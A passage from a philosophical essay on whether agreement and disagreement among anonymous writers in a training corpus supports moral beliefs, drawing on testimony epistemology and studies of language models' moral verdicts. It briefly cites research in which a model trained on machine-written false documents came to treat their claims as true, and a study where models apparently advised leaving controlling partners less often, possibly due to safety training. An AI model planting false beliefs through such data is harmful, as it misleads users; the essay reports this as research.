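For a blind follower, both probabilities are 1, so the odds do not change. The ratio is also 1 if someone reposts 80% of the true moral claims that Hazel makes on the animal-welfare forum and 80% of the false ones, so the reposts add no evidence for anyone who has read Hazel. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". But if another member would repost 90% of Hazel's true claims and only 60% of her false ones, each repost multiplies the odds by 1.5, as much as one of the ten independent writers did.

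This formulation raises a difficulty for ethics. Many philosophers would say that if torturing an animal for amusement is wrong, it could not have been otherwise, so it is unclear what people would have written if it were permissible. The same difficulty arises in mathematics. In both subjects, a reasonable solution is to compare how often people endorse true and false claims of a certain kind, which doesn't require imagining a world in which cruelty is permissible. The result depends on which other claims belong to that kind, and people may reasonably disagree about this.

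Jennifer Lackey argues that a person's agreement can be evidence even if they relied on someone else. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* presents her argument with a logic exam in which Chad copies his answer from Beth. If Chad copies autonomously, he checks Beth's answer or at least considers whether she is reliable, so his agreement gives an outsider some evidence. If he copies without thinking, he is not Beth's equal as a thinker, which Lackey says is why his answer adds nothing. She therefore sees no need for a general principle that dependent opinions do not count.

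Barnett accepts that careful copying can add support. Suppose that Beth is right five times in six, and that Chad finds and corrects half of her mistakes without spoiling any of her correct answers. When the two agree, their answer is right about 91% of the time, compared with 83% for Beth alone. But if Chad only appears to check her answers and never changes any, his agreement adds nothing.

Barnett rejects Lackey's larger conclusion with an example about sexing chickens. Dawn judges a chicken's sex by how it moves its head, while millions of other people judge by how it struts. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn calls a particular chicken female, and the millions call it male. An onlooker who knows all this should think the two answers equally likely, because one of two equally reliable methods has failed. The millions are competent and none of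 them copied anyone, but their opinions count as one because anybody who knew the first could have predicted the rest.

This matters for moral writing because people can share a method without meeting. If a million people answer moral questions by consulting the same scripture and reading it the same way, they amount to one witness. Barnett also describes a student who asks three reliable friends and adopts whichever answer most of them give. Her answer may be more reliable than any one friend's, but it adds nothing for someone who has already heard from all three. A machine-written page likewise adds nothing if the corpus also contains the machine's sources. Slocum and colleagues' false documents about baking are an extreme case. A single model wrote them all, so they amounted to no more than one witness, yet the model trained on them treated their claims as true.

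Lackey's point still gives some reason to treat agreement in a corpus as evidence, because many people do think before they repeat a moral claim. But a thoughtful repost and a thoughtless one may contain the same words. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a hearer who has no evidence either way may assume that two experts' opinions are independent. Goldman replied that people who work in the same field have very often learned from the same third person, even when they have not influenced each other. That reply seems even stronger for moral opinions, which most people first learn from parents, schools and religions that they share with many others.

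### Errors with a common cause

Even people who vote in secret may not vote independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists influences that can push many voters the same way, such as shared evidence, shared language and concepts, or a hot and noisy room. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, illustrate the problem with a murder. One witness reports that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together because all three witnesses saw only the jacket, and two of them reported what they had inferred from it.

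Bovens and Hartmann conclude that a coherent story should raise our confidence only if its sources are independent and partially reliable. Coherence doesn't help if the sources answer at random, and we don't need it if they never make mistakes. Olsson (2002) points out in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that novels are usually untrue, though they can be more coherent than real life. A corpus contains several coherent moralities. The cases for veganism and for traditional farming are both coherent, for example, but each may have spread from a few influential books.

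A common cause also limits how reliable a majority can become. Suppose the culture people grow up in is a good guide on three out of four moral questions. Each person has a 70% chance of being right on those questions and a 30% chance on the rest, which averages to 60%. If 1,001 such people erred independently, their majority would almost certainly be right, by Condorcet's theorem. But if they all grew up in the same culture, their majority is right only about 75% of the time, and adding more people from that culture would not help, because the majority almost always errs when the culture is a bad guide.

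For judgments on a scale, a standard statistical formula gives the cost of such dependence. Suppose n writers each rate, from 0 to 10, how bad it is to keep hens in cages, and we want to estimate the right rating by averaging theirs. Let r be the correlation between any two writers' errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always move together. If every writer's errors have the same spread, the average is as precise as one from this many fully independent writers:

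effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between writers is only 0.01, a million writers count as about 100 independent ones. The first hundred count as about 50, and the other 999,900 add only about 50 more. The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, however many writers there are. A correlation of 0.1 therefore limits it to ten.

The formula applies to averages, so it does not give the probability that a majority is right about a yes-or-no question. It also assumes that the writers' errors cancel out in the long run. If everybody rates the cages two points too low because they like cheap eggs, the average will be two points too low for a crowd of any size. Nobody has measured the correlation for the moral opinions in a training corpus, and it is hard to see how anybody could without a list of correct answers. Still, a correlation of 0.01 is slight,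 and the opinions of people who share a language, a religion or a favourite columnist are probably more correlated than that.

### Majorities that contradict themselves

So far, the crowd has faced one question at a time. When the questions are connected, a crowd of perfectly consistent people can produce an inconsistent set of majority views, as List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, explain. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Suppose that writers on meat fall into three equal groups:

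| | Animal suffering matters morally | If it matters, eating meat is wrong | Eating meat is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group B | Yes | No | No |
| Group C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each group's views are consistent. For example, Group B thinks people may eat animals that lived and died without suffering, and Group C thinks animal suffering does not matter but that eating meat would be wrong if it did. Yet two-thirds of the writers accept the first claim, two-thirds accept the second, and two-thirds reject the conclusion that follows from them. Someone who adopted the majority view on every question would hold a contradictory position that no writer holds.

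List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem also affects procedures other than majority voting. No procedure can guarantee consistent results if it accepts every consistent combination of individual views, treats all individuals alike, and settles each claim by the same rule, based only on people's views about that claim. The usual solution is to give up the last requirement. A group might vote on the premises and accept whatever follows, or vote on the conclusion and ignore the premises. In the example, the same individual views lead the group to conclude that eating meat is wrong under the first method and permissible under the second.

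A language model can follow either method, because it predicts each answer from the preceding text. If it were trained on the writing of these three groups and a user asked only whether eating meat is wrong, its best estimate of the probability of "yes" would be one third. If the conversation had already affirmed both premises, the best estimate would be close to 1, since only Group A accepts both. The same model could therefore give opposite verdicts on meat depending on the order of the questions. Each answer would accurately reflect the corpus, but together they would not amount to a consistent belief across tasks.

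Near-unanimity can prevent widely accepted claims from contradicting one another. If more than two-thirds of writers accept each of three claims, fewer than a third reject each one, so at least one writer must accept all three. The three claims are then consistent, provided that each writer's own views are consistent. If 99% accept each claim, a contradiction would require at least a hundred connected claims.

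### Agreement about cruelty

Agreement in a corpus can support a moral claim, but only under fairly demanding conditions. The writers must be at least slightly more likely to endorse true claims of that kind than false ones. Enough of them must have reached the claim in ways that would not all go wrong together, and the influences they share must not be misleading. People who disagreed must also have been free to say so, since otherwise the agreement may only show what was safe to write.

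The claim that torturing an animal for amusement is wrong does well on the last condition, since people can defend cruelty anonymously. Writers also reach the claim by different routes. Immanuel Kant condemned cruelty to animals because he thought it makes people cruel to one another. Utilitarians condemn it because of the suffering, and Jains because they reject violence against living things. These are different methods in Barnett's sense. They lead to different conclusions about eating meat, which Kant accepted and Jains reject, so nobody could have assumed in advance that they would agree about torture. The disagreement about meat slightly strengthens the evidence from their agreement about cruelty, because it suggests that the writers are not all repeating one source.

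Three traditions are still only a few witnesses, however. If each is only 1.5 times as likely to condemn cruelty if it is wrong as if it is not, the three together raise a 50% probability that it is wrong to about 77%, and it would take ten to reach 98%. The traditions may also be less separate than their arguments suggest. Perhaps nearly everyone recoils from seeing an animal in pain, and Kant, the utilitarians and the Jains each found a reason for a verdict they already felt. In that case, their agreement is about as much evidence as the feeling itself. The feeling does count for something, since it responds to the animal's pain, which is at least relevant to whether hurting it is wrong, but the people who enjoyed watching cats burn in Paris presumably had it too.

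## What disagreement among unidentified writers does to a moral belief

Traditions that agree it is wrong to torture animals for amusement disagree about whether it is wrong to eat them, and so do the writers in a training corpus. When two people who know each other disagree, each can consider how good the other's judgment usually is. A system trained on the corpus has to decide how much a disagreement should change its confidence in a moral belief without knowing how good either side's judgment is.

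### Strangers' verdicts on a forum

On a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a conflict in their own lives and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. A voter can blame the poster, the other party, everybody or nobody, or ask for more information. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), in *Scruples*, collected 32,766 of these stories with 626,714 verdicts, a median of eight per story. In one, the poster shut the door on a salesperson before hearing any of the pitch, and all seven voters blamed the salesperson.

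In the part of the collection for which Lourie and colleagues give figures, 54.4% of verdicts blamed the other party, 29.8% the story's author, 8.9% nobody and 4.8% everybody. These totals do not show how often voters disagreed about a story, because they would be possible even if every vote had been unanimous. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) give a better idea in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, where they grouped dilemmas from the second half of 2024 by the size of the majority, from nearly even to nearly unanimous. The groups contained similar numbers of dilemmas, and the majority was below 70% in roughly two cases out of five.

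Voters condemn some kinds of behaviour much more often than others. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) analysed 369,161 posts from the forum and found an average condemnation rate of 31%. The rate was 45% for cheating, 43% for deliberate dishonesty and 39% for intentional harm, but only 24% for failing to do what a partner, relative or friend expected. A rate near 50% leaves the most room for voters to disagree about individual cases, but it could also come from near-unanimous votes that went opposite ways in different cases.

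The forum shows the system's problem on a small scale, since its voters are strangers with usernames, and Russo and colleagues note that language models train extensively on it. But it is a narrow sample. In *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues surveyed 45 collections of moral judgments and traced most of them to three, including *Scruples*, that rely mainly on Reddit and paid online workers. They describe Reddit's users as mostly young North American men. Voters can also read earlier comments before they vote, so their verdicts are not fully independent.

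### How models judge the same cases

Models match human voters best where the voters agree. Russo and colleagues rewrote 1,618 dilemmas to disguise their origin, in case the models had memorised the verdicts. They asked each model about each dilemma as many times as people had voted on it, then compared how often the model and the people called the behaviour acceptable. For the GPT models, the average gap was 25 percentage points, rising to 34 where people were most evenly divided. With an even split, a 34-point gap means the model gave the same answer, usually "acceptable", about 84 times in 100.

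Even when voters largely agree, a model's verdict may depend on details that should not matter. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, used 11,270 posts on which at least 70% of voters agreed. Changing the sex of one person in the story reversed 5% to 19% of verdicts, depending on the model. For example, all four models cleared a man who refused to move near his boyfriend's university, but three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend.

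van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, changed how a story was told while keeping the conflict the same. Small edits altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is about what one would expect from simply asking the models again. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%. Ambiguous cases were the least stable. The models also blamed the narrator more often if the story mentioned that most people the narrator had asked disapproved, so they gave some weight to the reported opinion of people they knew nothing about. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may be steadier.

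Lourie and colleagues point out that when a model predicts 50% for a verdict, the voters may have split evenly, or they may all have agreed and the model cannot predict which way. To distinguish these cases, they changed the final layer of their own models to predict a range of possible vote shares. Ordinary language models produce only a single probability for each answer.

People, too, sometimes change their minds when they learn only how strangers voted. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, asked 2,159 people for verdicts on dilemmas from the forum, showed some of them only how its voters had split, and asked again. Participants who saw nothing about other people's views changed their verdict or became less confident in 5.3% of cases. Those who saw the split did so in 15.9% of cases, and in 27.3% when they were in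 the minority. Chen and colleagues leave open whether participants were right to change their minds.

### Conciliationism and the steadfast view

In philosophy, your epistemic peer on a question is someone as good as you at judging it. Conciliationists hold that when a peer disagrees with you, you should move towards the peer's view. Defenders of the steadfast view hold that you may sometimes keep your confidence the same or nearly the same.

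Elga (2007) uses a case about horse races in *Reflection and Disagreement* to defend the equal weight view, a conciliationist position. Suppose Ruth and Owen are equally good at judging close finishes. Ruth is confident that horse A won, and Owen is just as confident that horse B did. If Ruth could be 70% sure of being right simply because the judgment is hers, then after a hundred such disagreements she could conclude that she had been right about 70 times and Owen about 30. She could then decide that she is the better judge without having checked any of the results. Elga thinks this is absurd and concludes that Ruth should give each of them a 50% chance of being right.

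The equal weight view does not always require Ruth to split her confidence evenly between her answer and Owen's. She should ask what chance she would have given herself of being right, before working on the question, if they disagreed in these circumstances. Suppose they divide a restaurant bill, and she gets $28 each while he gets $280. She can reasonably favour her own answer, because she would have expected that anyone who got such an absurd figure had probably made a mistake.

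On the right-reasons view, one of the steadfast positions, how people should respond to disagreement depends on who assessed the evidence correctly. If the evidence supports Ruth's conclusion and she saw that it did, she may keep her belief, and Owen should change his. Defenders of the view point out that the two are not in the same position, since at most one of them has assessed the evidence correctly. Elga replies that even if Ruth did judge better, comparing her answers with Owen's gives her no evidence that she did.

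Both sides assume that the hearer has reached her own view, but a system that has learned only from people's verdicts has not done so. If it leans towards "permissible" on eating meat, it got that leaning from the writers, so the leaning can't count as a further opinion to set against theirs. Disagreement challenges a judgment Ruth has already made, whereas the system simply has divided evidence and nothing else to go on. The system could be steadfast only by assessing the arguments in the corpus for itself, and its belief would then no longer rest on testimony alone.

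### Peers, average judges or no weight

The system might treat every unknown writer as its peer. But this gives it no figure to work with, because it has no record of its own on moral questions that is independent of the writers. It could instead treat each writer as an average judge, which requires an estimate of how good the average is. Suppose that 100 independent writers discuss eating meat, that 70 call it permissible and 30 call it wrong, and that each is right with probability p. Starting from even odds, the odds that the majority is right are:

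odds = (p / (1 − p))⁴⁰

The exponent is 40 because 30 of the majority's votes cancel the minority's 30.

| Chance that each writer is right | Chance that the majority of 70 is right |
|---|---|
| 55% | over 99.9% |
| 51% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 49% | 17% |

Disagreement among equals does not always call for suspending judgment. Elga accepts that if 99 independent peers reach a different answer from yours, their numbers should overwhelm your opinion. But how much the numbers should count depends heavily on the writers' competence, which anonymity hides. If the system thinks it equally likely that the writers are right 49% and 51% of the time, the two possibilities cancel out, and a 70 to 30 split among a hundred writers gives it no evidence about which side is right. Dependence between writers also weakens the evidence. If the hundred amount to ten independent voices, split seven to three,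 the majority has only a 69% chance of being right, even if each voice is right 55% of the time.

The system could avoid these difficulties by giving unknown writers no weight, but it would then have no testimony about anything. It would also have to give up the belief that torturing an animal for amusement is wrong, which comes from the same kinds of writers. To keep that belief, the system needs a reason to trust these writers more about cruelty than about meat. One such reason is that most writers eat meat, which may bias their views on it, while few gain anything from cruelty.

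### Clusters of controversy

The equal weight view seems to require people to give up most of their political and moral convictions, since most of us have thoughtful friends who disagree with us. Elga replies that we seldom regard those friends as peers. His example is Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of this. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she has grounds for expecting Beth to be wrong about it. In arithmetic, by contrast, Ann can judge someone's skill at multiplication without first knowing the disputed answer.

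Opinions about meat also come in clusters. Someone who thinks that eating meat is wrong will probably have views about leather, hunting, zoos and whether animals have rights, and a cattle farmer will disagree with many of them. On Elga's account, each may reasonably regard the other as a poor judge of whether eating meat is wrong. This helps people who already hold a position, but a system at the start of training has none from which to assess either cluster. Grading writers by the claims on which nearly everyone agrees would not separate the clusters, because vegans and farmers both condemn torture for amusement.

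If the system leans towards one side by the end of training and therefore trusts writers on the other side less, it is treating the composition of its corpus as evidence of who judges well. With more vegan websites in the corpus, it would have trusted the farmers less instead. A similar complaint applies to Ann, who might have had Beth's opinions if she had grown up in Beth's family, but Ann has at least been able to think through the related questions. Anonymity also makes the writers harder to assess, because an unsigned comment about meat may be all the system has from one of them, whereas Ann knows Beth's views on souls and infants.

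### McGrath's argument

Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that beliefs about controversial moral questions do not amount to knowledge. She calls a belief "controversial" in a technical sense if someone denies it and you have no more reason to think that this person is mistaken than that you are. Her argument is then short:

1. Our beliefs about hotly contested moral questions are controversial in this sense.
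2. Controversial beliefs do not amount to knowledge.
3. So our beliefs about these questions do not amount to knowledge.

The first premise has drawn most of the criticism. According to the Prindle Institute's *What Should You Do in the Face of Moral Disagreement?*, McGrath's reason for it is that we have no independent way to identify moral experts and so should regard anyone as a peer on moral matters. King (2011), in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, replies that the premise lacks adequate support and is probably false.

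In *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, Sherman objects that people can sometimes reasonably claim to be better placed to judge than their opponents. King and McGrath already agree that William Wilberforce could claim this over the defenders of slavery, and Sherman suggests that supporters of marriage equality and gender equality can claim it today. Sherman proposes that we have further grounds for this claim if we believe that almost everyone who considers the matter admits that some people are better placed to judge, that our opponents would admit it too, and that we can plausibly explain why those who are worse placed have not noticed.

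Sherman's proposal gives each side an argument in the dispute over eating meat. Vegans and farmers might agree that appetite and income can distort a person's judgment, and habit would explain why meat-eaters had not noticed the distortion in themselves. But they might also agree that living with farm animals improves a person's judgment, and a farmer could explain that city people don't know what they have missed. The system could use either argument only if it knew which writers had money at stake or had lived with farm animals. Some writers mention these things, but their claims may be false.

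Katia Vavova replies to the principle behind McGrath's argument by distinguishing between lacking an independent reason to think you are right and having an independent reason to think you are wrong. She holds that only the second requires you to become less confident. In a very deep moral disagreement, setting aside everything in dispute may leave no common ground on which to assess the other person. You then have no good reason to consider them reliable, and so no good reason to think you have made a mistake.

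When the writers are anonymous, the result depends on which of these principles is applied. McGrath's definition requires only that there be no reason to think the other party more likely to be mistaken, and a system that knows nothing about its writers easily meets that condition. Vavova requires a positive reason for doubt, which an unknown writer's bare denial may not provide. Ruth can therefore keep some confidence in her belief when a stranger disagrees, because her own reflection on eating meat still supports it. The system has less support for its belief. If that belief rests only on writers it knows nothing about, their competence is as uncertain as that of the writers who disagree.

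McGrath's conclusion about the contested claim therefore seems right for a system that relies on testimony alone, even if it is wrong for many people. But a belief that falls short of knowledge can still have some support. Sherman observes that on some accounts of knowledge, it would not be very troubling to learn that our beliefs fall somewhat short of it. If a system had grounds for thinking that the writers on one side of the debate about eating meat were slightly better judges, it could reasonably lean toward their view, though it would not have grounds for a flat verdict.

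### Real and apparent conflict

Some of the disagreement in a corpus is only apparent. One writer who calls eating meat wrong may be thinking of chickens in crowded sheds, while another who calls it permissible may be thinking of a deer hunted to feed a family. If each heard the other's example, they might agree about both.

Writers can also use the same word in different senses. Yudkin and colleagues note that "asshole" is a judgment of character, whereas "wrong" applies to an act, so two voters might give opposite verdicts on someone who did a bad thing for a forgivable reason without disagreeing about anything. In practice the two judgments usually agree. When other people rated the wrongness of dilemmas collected from a representative sample of Americans, the kinds of behaviour rated worst were mostly those the forum condemned most often (a correlation of 0.68).

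Other conflicts arise from differences in local norms. Serving beef to a guest may be generous in one town and a grave insult in another, so a writer who calls it "fine" and one who calls it "unforgivable" may both be right about where they live. Moral relativists go further and hold that moral claims are true only relative to a standpoint. On that view, "eating meat is wrong" could be true by the standards of a Jain community and false by those of a ranching one, so writers who disagree about it could both be right.

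Some philosophers doubt that moral disagreement is a conflict between beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* gives the example of Jane, who thinks that eating meat is wrong, and Eric, who denies it. If moral convictions are beliefs about what is true, Jane and Eric cannot both be right. Non-cognitivists hold that Jane's conviction is an attitude towards eating meat, such as dislike, that clashes with Eric's attitude. They would still be in conflict, but neither would be wrong in the way someone can be wrong about the age of the Earth.

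A reader of unattributed text can sometimes tell why writers seem to disagree. Differences in circumstances are the easiest to recognise because writers usually mention them, as people who condemn factory farms do. The surrounding sentences often show which sense of a word a writer means. Local norms are harder to identify, since a page that has lost its author and site may also have lost its location. Reading more would not settle whether relativism is true, because that is a philosophical dispute rather than a missing detail. Models' trouble with changes in point of view also suggests that they sometimes infer circumstances from how a story is told.

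Sorting out the apparent conflicts would narrow the dispute about meat but not end it. Philosophers who agree on every detail of an imaginary farm, where the animals live well and die without fear or pain, still disagree about whether it is wrong to kill and eat them.

### What people do not bother to write

People write far more about disputed moral questions than about those everyone considers settled. Few people post that it is wrong to torture a cat, because nobody they know would deny it. Counting explicit statements can therefore make people look more divided than they are. Suppose that 990 people out of 1,000 think torturing animals for amusement is wrong and 10 do not. If 1% of the majority and half of the dissenters put their view in writing, the corpus will contain about ten statements that it is wrong and five that it is not. A 99% majority will look like a two-to-one majority,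 close to the hypothetical 70 to 30 split over meat.

The forum has a similar gap. Yudkin and colleagues point out that its posts probably leave out extreme or clearly wrong acts, since people ask for a verdict when they are in doubt. A reader who took the forum as a guide to morality in general would conclude that people disagree about most moral questions.

Assumptions that a community shares can also go unstated. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared four models with the top-voted human advice on 11,565 posts from a Reddit forum about relationships. The forum's members take it as obvious that someone with a controlling partner should leave, and they rarely give reasons. Their advice presupposes that the person has money and somewhere to go. On 153 posts where most comments favoured leaving, the models recommended it about half as often as the top-voted comments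 did, although they often recognised the same harms. Van Nuenen suggests safety training as one plausible cause, so the result doesn't show that the models missed an unstated assumption. Votes on this forum also reward certainty and hide ambivalence, according to van Nuenen, which would make the community look more united than it is.

A language model learns from what writers assume as well as from what they state, which partly corrects the distortion. Novelists show that a character is a villain by having him hurt a dog, laws set penalties for cruelty without arguing that it is bad, and people on both sides of the meat debate use torture as an example of what everyone rejects. A model has to learn to predict all of this text, which takes for granted that torturing animals is wrong.

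Text can take a mistaken moral belief for granted as easily as a true one. Ancient writers mentioned their slaves as casually as modern writers mention meat. Most people who see nothing wrong with eating meat never say so and just share recipes. Counting only explicit arguments would therefore exaggerate the share of people who think it is wrong. Counting every recipe as a vote for "permissible" would treat a habit as a considered judgment. A corpus may contain no argument for a moral assumption because everyone has good grounds for it, or because hardly anyone has thought to question it.

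## Whether a reductionist can accept moral beliefs drawn from a corpus

Writers who assumed slavery was acceptable were as confident as writers who now assume cruelty is wrong, so a confident tone gives a hearer no reason to believe either. Reductionists require a reason to believe testimony, and that reason can't ultimately rest on more testimony. Ruth has seen Owen's earlier pets herself, but a system that has learned about cruelty and meat only from text would have to find its grounds in the text or in its own reasoning.

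### Reasons to trust this speaker

Local reductionists require a hearer to have reasons to think that the particular speaker is reliable on the particular occasion. The system could perhaps assemble a track record for a columnist whose articles kept their bylines, but it has none for the writer of an unsigned comment about eating meat. Most of the moral testimony in its corpus therefore fails the local requirement, as would similar testimony on any other subject.

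Critics think the requirement is too strict even for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a traveller in a new country who asks a stranger for directions and hears that her hotel is three blocks down the road. She seems justified in believing this, although she knows almost nothing about the stranger. Kenyon, a local reductionist, replies that a hearer who knows very little about a speaker can still draw on the context. The traveller has a good deal of context to draw on, since people usually know the streets they walk along and rarely gain by misdirecting a tourist.

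Text also has a context, and models can learn some cues about its source. But the context of a moral claim is better evidence of the writer's sincerity than of their competence. Someone who comments under a brisket recipe that eating meat is fine probably eats meat and means it. The traveller can assume that local people know where the hotel is because they live there. But living among meat-eaters does not make anyone a good judge of whether eating meat is wrong.

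Another objection is based on evidence from social psychology that people are poor at noticing when testimony is false, though some philosophers dispute this evidence. If justified belief requires a hearer to be good at this, people have much less justified belief than we assume. Models may be worse than people at noticing false testimony during training, since models trained by Slocum and colleagues absorbed plausible claims from documents labelled as false.

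Local reductionism also seems to imply that a three-year-old is not justified in believing her parents, because she has not yet confirmed enough of what they say. A reductionist could accept this and say that her beliefs become justified later, once she has more experience. The reductionist could say the same about the system, which needs its positive reasons by the end of training, not when it first reads a claim.

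### Reasons to trust moral testimony in general

Global reductionists require reasons to think that testimony is generally reliable. If the system had reasons to think that moral testimony is generally reliable, it would not need to know who wrote any particular comment.

The standard objection is that nobody can get these reasons without circularity. If Ruth confirms Owen's reports by asking his sister, she has to check the sister too, and she may end up asking Owen. Coady added that nobody has the time or resources to confirm enough of history, medicine and biology in person. Ruth can at least visit Owen's flat to check his reports, but a system trained only on text can check a writer's claims only against what other writers say.

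Some reductionists reply that hearers can use inference to the best explanation. This helps the system because it has processed the texts, so it does not have to take anyone's word that a hundred of them give the same date for a battle. If letters, ledgers and newspapers from both sides agree on the date, the most likely explanation is that the battle took place then. If the texts are reasonably independent, the system could therefore use the corpus alone to build up grounds for trusting testimony about battles.

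Agreement on a moral claim has more rival explanations than agreement on a date. Soldiers on opposite sides are unlikely to have learned the same wrong date from their parents, but people often learn the same moral views that way. When writers disagree, the system can at least calculate an upper limit on their reliability. Suppose that 70 of 100 writers call eating meat permissible, 30 call it wrong, and they all mean the same thing. Then either 70% of them are right or 30% are, so testimony on this question is at most 70% reliable. If 99 of 100 condemn torturing animals for amusement, either 99% or 1% are right, and the system cannot tell which from the split alone.

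Elizabeth Fricker objects that testimony is not a single kind that can be reliable or unreliable as a whole. Her point applies within morality too. Suppose nine-tenths of the moral claims in a corpus concern matters people agree on and are right 98% of the time, while the rest concern contested matters and are right half the time. Moral testimony is then about 93% reliable overall, but it would be a mistake to give the contested claim that eating meat is permissible a 93% chance of being true. If contested claims made up half the corpus, the overall figure would fall to 74% and would greatly understate the reliability of testimony about cruelty. The system needs separate grounds for each kind of claim.

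### No independent check

In 2008, Sarah McGrath gave a reason to think that nobody can supply such grounds on disputed questions. To identify moral experts, she wrote, we would need an "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy", a passage Sherman quotes in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*. In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, she compares moral experts with weather apps and cobblers. Anyone can check which of two apps is more reliable by going outside, and a customer can judge two cobblers by wearing the shoes they make, whatever their theories of shoemaking. But when Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, give different answers to a moral question, we can choose between them only by using our own moral judgment.

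A reductionist could turn this into an argument against moral testimony:

1. A hearer has positive reasons to think someone reliable on a subject only if some check, independent of disputed judgments about that subject, shows that the person tends to be right.
2. No such check exists for controversial moral questions.
3. So a hearer has no positive reasons to think anyone reliable on controversial moral questions.

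McGrath does not go this far, because she thinks that people could in principle get moral knowledge by deferring to others, and that ethics differs from weather forecasting in degree. Her *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) raises a puzzle for moral realists, who hold that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. If there are such facts, some people should know more of them than others, so it is puzzling that deferring to those people looks odd. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* illustrates the puzzle with two cases. Luc believes that Tartu is in Estonia because a geography expert told him so, and nobody objects. John believes that eating meat is permissible because Stephanie, whom he regards as a moral expert, told him so, and this seems suspicious. One solution is that moral experts may exist, but John has no independent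 way to check whether Stephanie is one.

The lack of a check also leads to what philosophers call the credentials problem. Only people with good moral judgment can recognise a moral expert, and they hardly need one. By contrast, Pierson and Gibert point out that someone with a terrible sense of direction can still find out who has a good one. The credentials problem is most severe for a system at the start of training, which needs moral instruction more than any adult does and has no moral judgment with which to choose its instructors.

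The problem is less severe for people in between. Ruth might follow a good argument about meat that she could never have thought of, just as a student can check a proof that she could not have written. But she would be using her own moral judgment, and the system has to acquire moral judgment before it can do the same.

### Testing moral judges without an answer key

One way round McGrath's argument is to test people on undisputed moral questions, but such a test is better at exposing bad judges than at finding good ones. A writer who condemns slavery and the torture of animals would pass, and we might then trust that writer about meat, but almost everyone else would pass too. Suppose that good moral judges get such questions right 99% of the time and poor ones 95%. Ten right answers multiply the odds that a writer is a good judge by only about 1.5, whereas one wrong answer divides them by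 five. The test therefore cannot help us choose between a vegan and a farmer who both pass.

Researchers can also test consistency without knowing the right answers. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that retelling a story from another point of view changed 24.3% of models' verdicts. If the right verdict does not depend on who tells the story, at least one verdict in each changed pair was wrong, so at least 12% of all the verdicts were wrong. Researchers can test people in a similar way. Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes a large online study of how irrelevant factors influence moral philosophers' intuitions about imaginary cases. Such tests put an upper limit on how reliable a judge can be, but they cannot show that a judge is reliable, because a slave-owner who gave the same verdict however the story was told would pass them perfectly.

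A good judge should also respond to relevant facts. Hazel changed her mind about sport fishing after she read about pain in fish, and that counts in her favour. But deciding which facts are relevant is itself a moral judgment, and a racist's verdicts may respond reliably to facts about ancestry. The test works where both sides agree about which facts matter, so it could count against a writer who thinks pain in fish would make fishing wrong but refuses to look at the evidence.

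McGrath suggests another kind of evidence. If Ruth has often disagreed with Owen about moral questions and later come to agree with him, she has some reason to think he is right where they still disagree. Pierson and Gibert ask whether the same reasoning could apply to whole traditions, since utilitarians were early critics of several practices that most people now condemn. Jeremy Bentham, for instance, objected early to the treatment of animals, and John Stuart Mill to the treatment of women. McGrath allows that such a record would count in favour of utilitarianism, but says a fair test would compare it with the record of Kantians and others.

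A system trained on dated text could make this comparison on a large scale by looking for writers whose unpopular views later became common. This would show who anticipated later opinion, which is evidence of good judgment only if opinion improved. In 1920, the same method would have ranked the early advocates of eugenics highly. McGrath also says that if moral theorists had a breakthrough and all came to agree, we might be able to tell who the experts are. Such agreement would be better evidence, particularly if the theorists started from rival theories, but they have not reached it on eating meat.

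### What a text-trained system could use

The system might trust writers about meat because their views fit what it already believes about leather, hunting and zoos. But it learned those beliefs from the same body of writers, so it would be relying on their testimony to justify trusting their testimony. No reductionist should accept this reasoning, which is circular in the same way as the case of Owen and his sister, but involves more people.

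Ruth is only partly in the same circle. A critic might point out that she learned most of her moral views from parents and teachers, but she has also been hurt, heard a dog yelp and sometimes regretted what she did, so she has had chances to find her teachers wrong without relying on another teacher.

A writer's accuracy about checkable facts is better evidence. The system can check arithmetic itself and compare many factual claims with independent texts. Fletcher (2016), in *Moral Testimony: Once More with Feeling*, explains how such accuracy can support a moral claim. Suppose Ruth and Owen both believe that eating fish is wrong if fish feel pain when caught, and Owen is an expert on animal pain. When he tells her that eating fish is wrong, she can infer that fish feel pain when caught and then draw the moral conclusion herself. Fletcher thinks much of our trust in other people's moral views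 works this way. We assume that they know the facts and share our beliefs about which ones matter.

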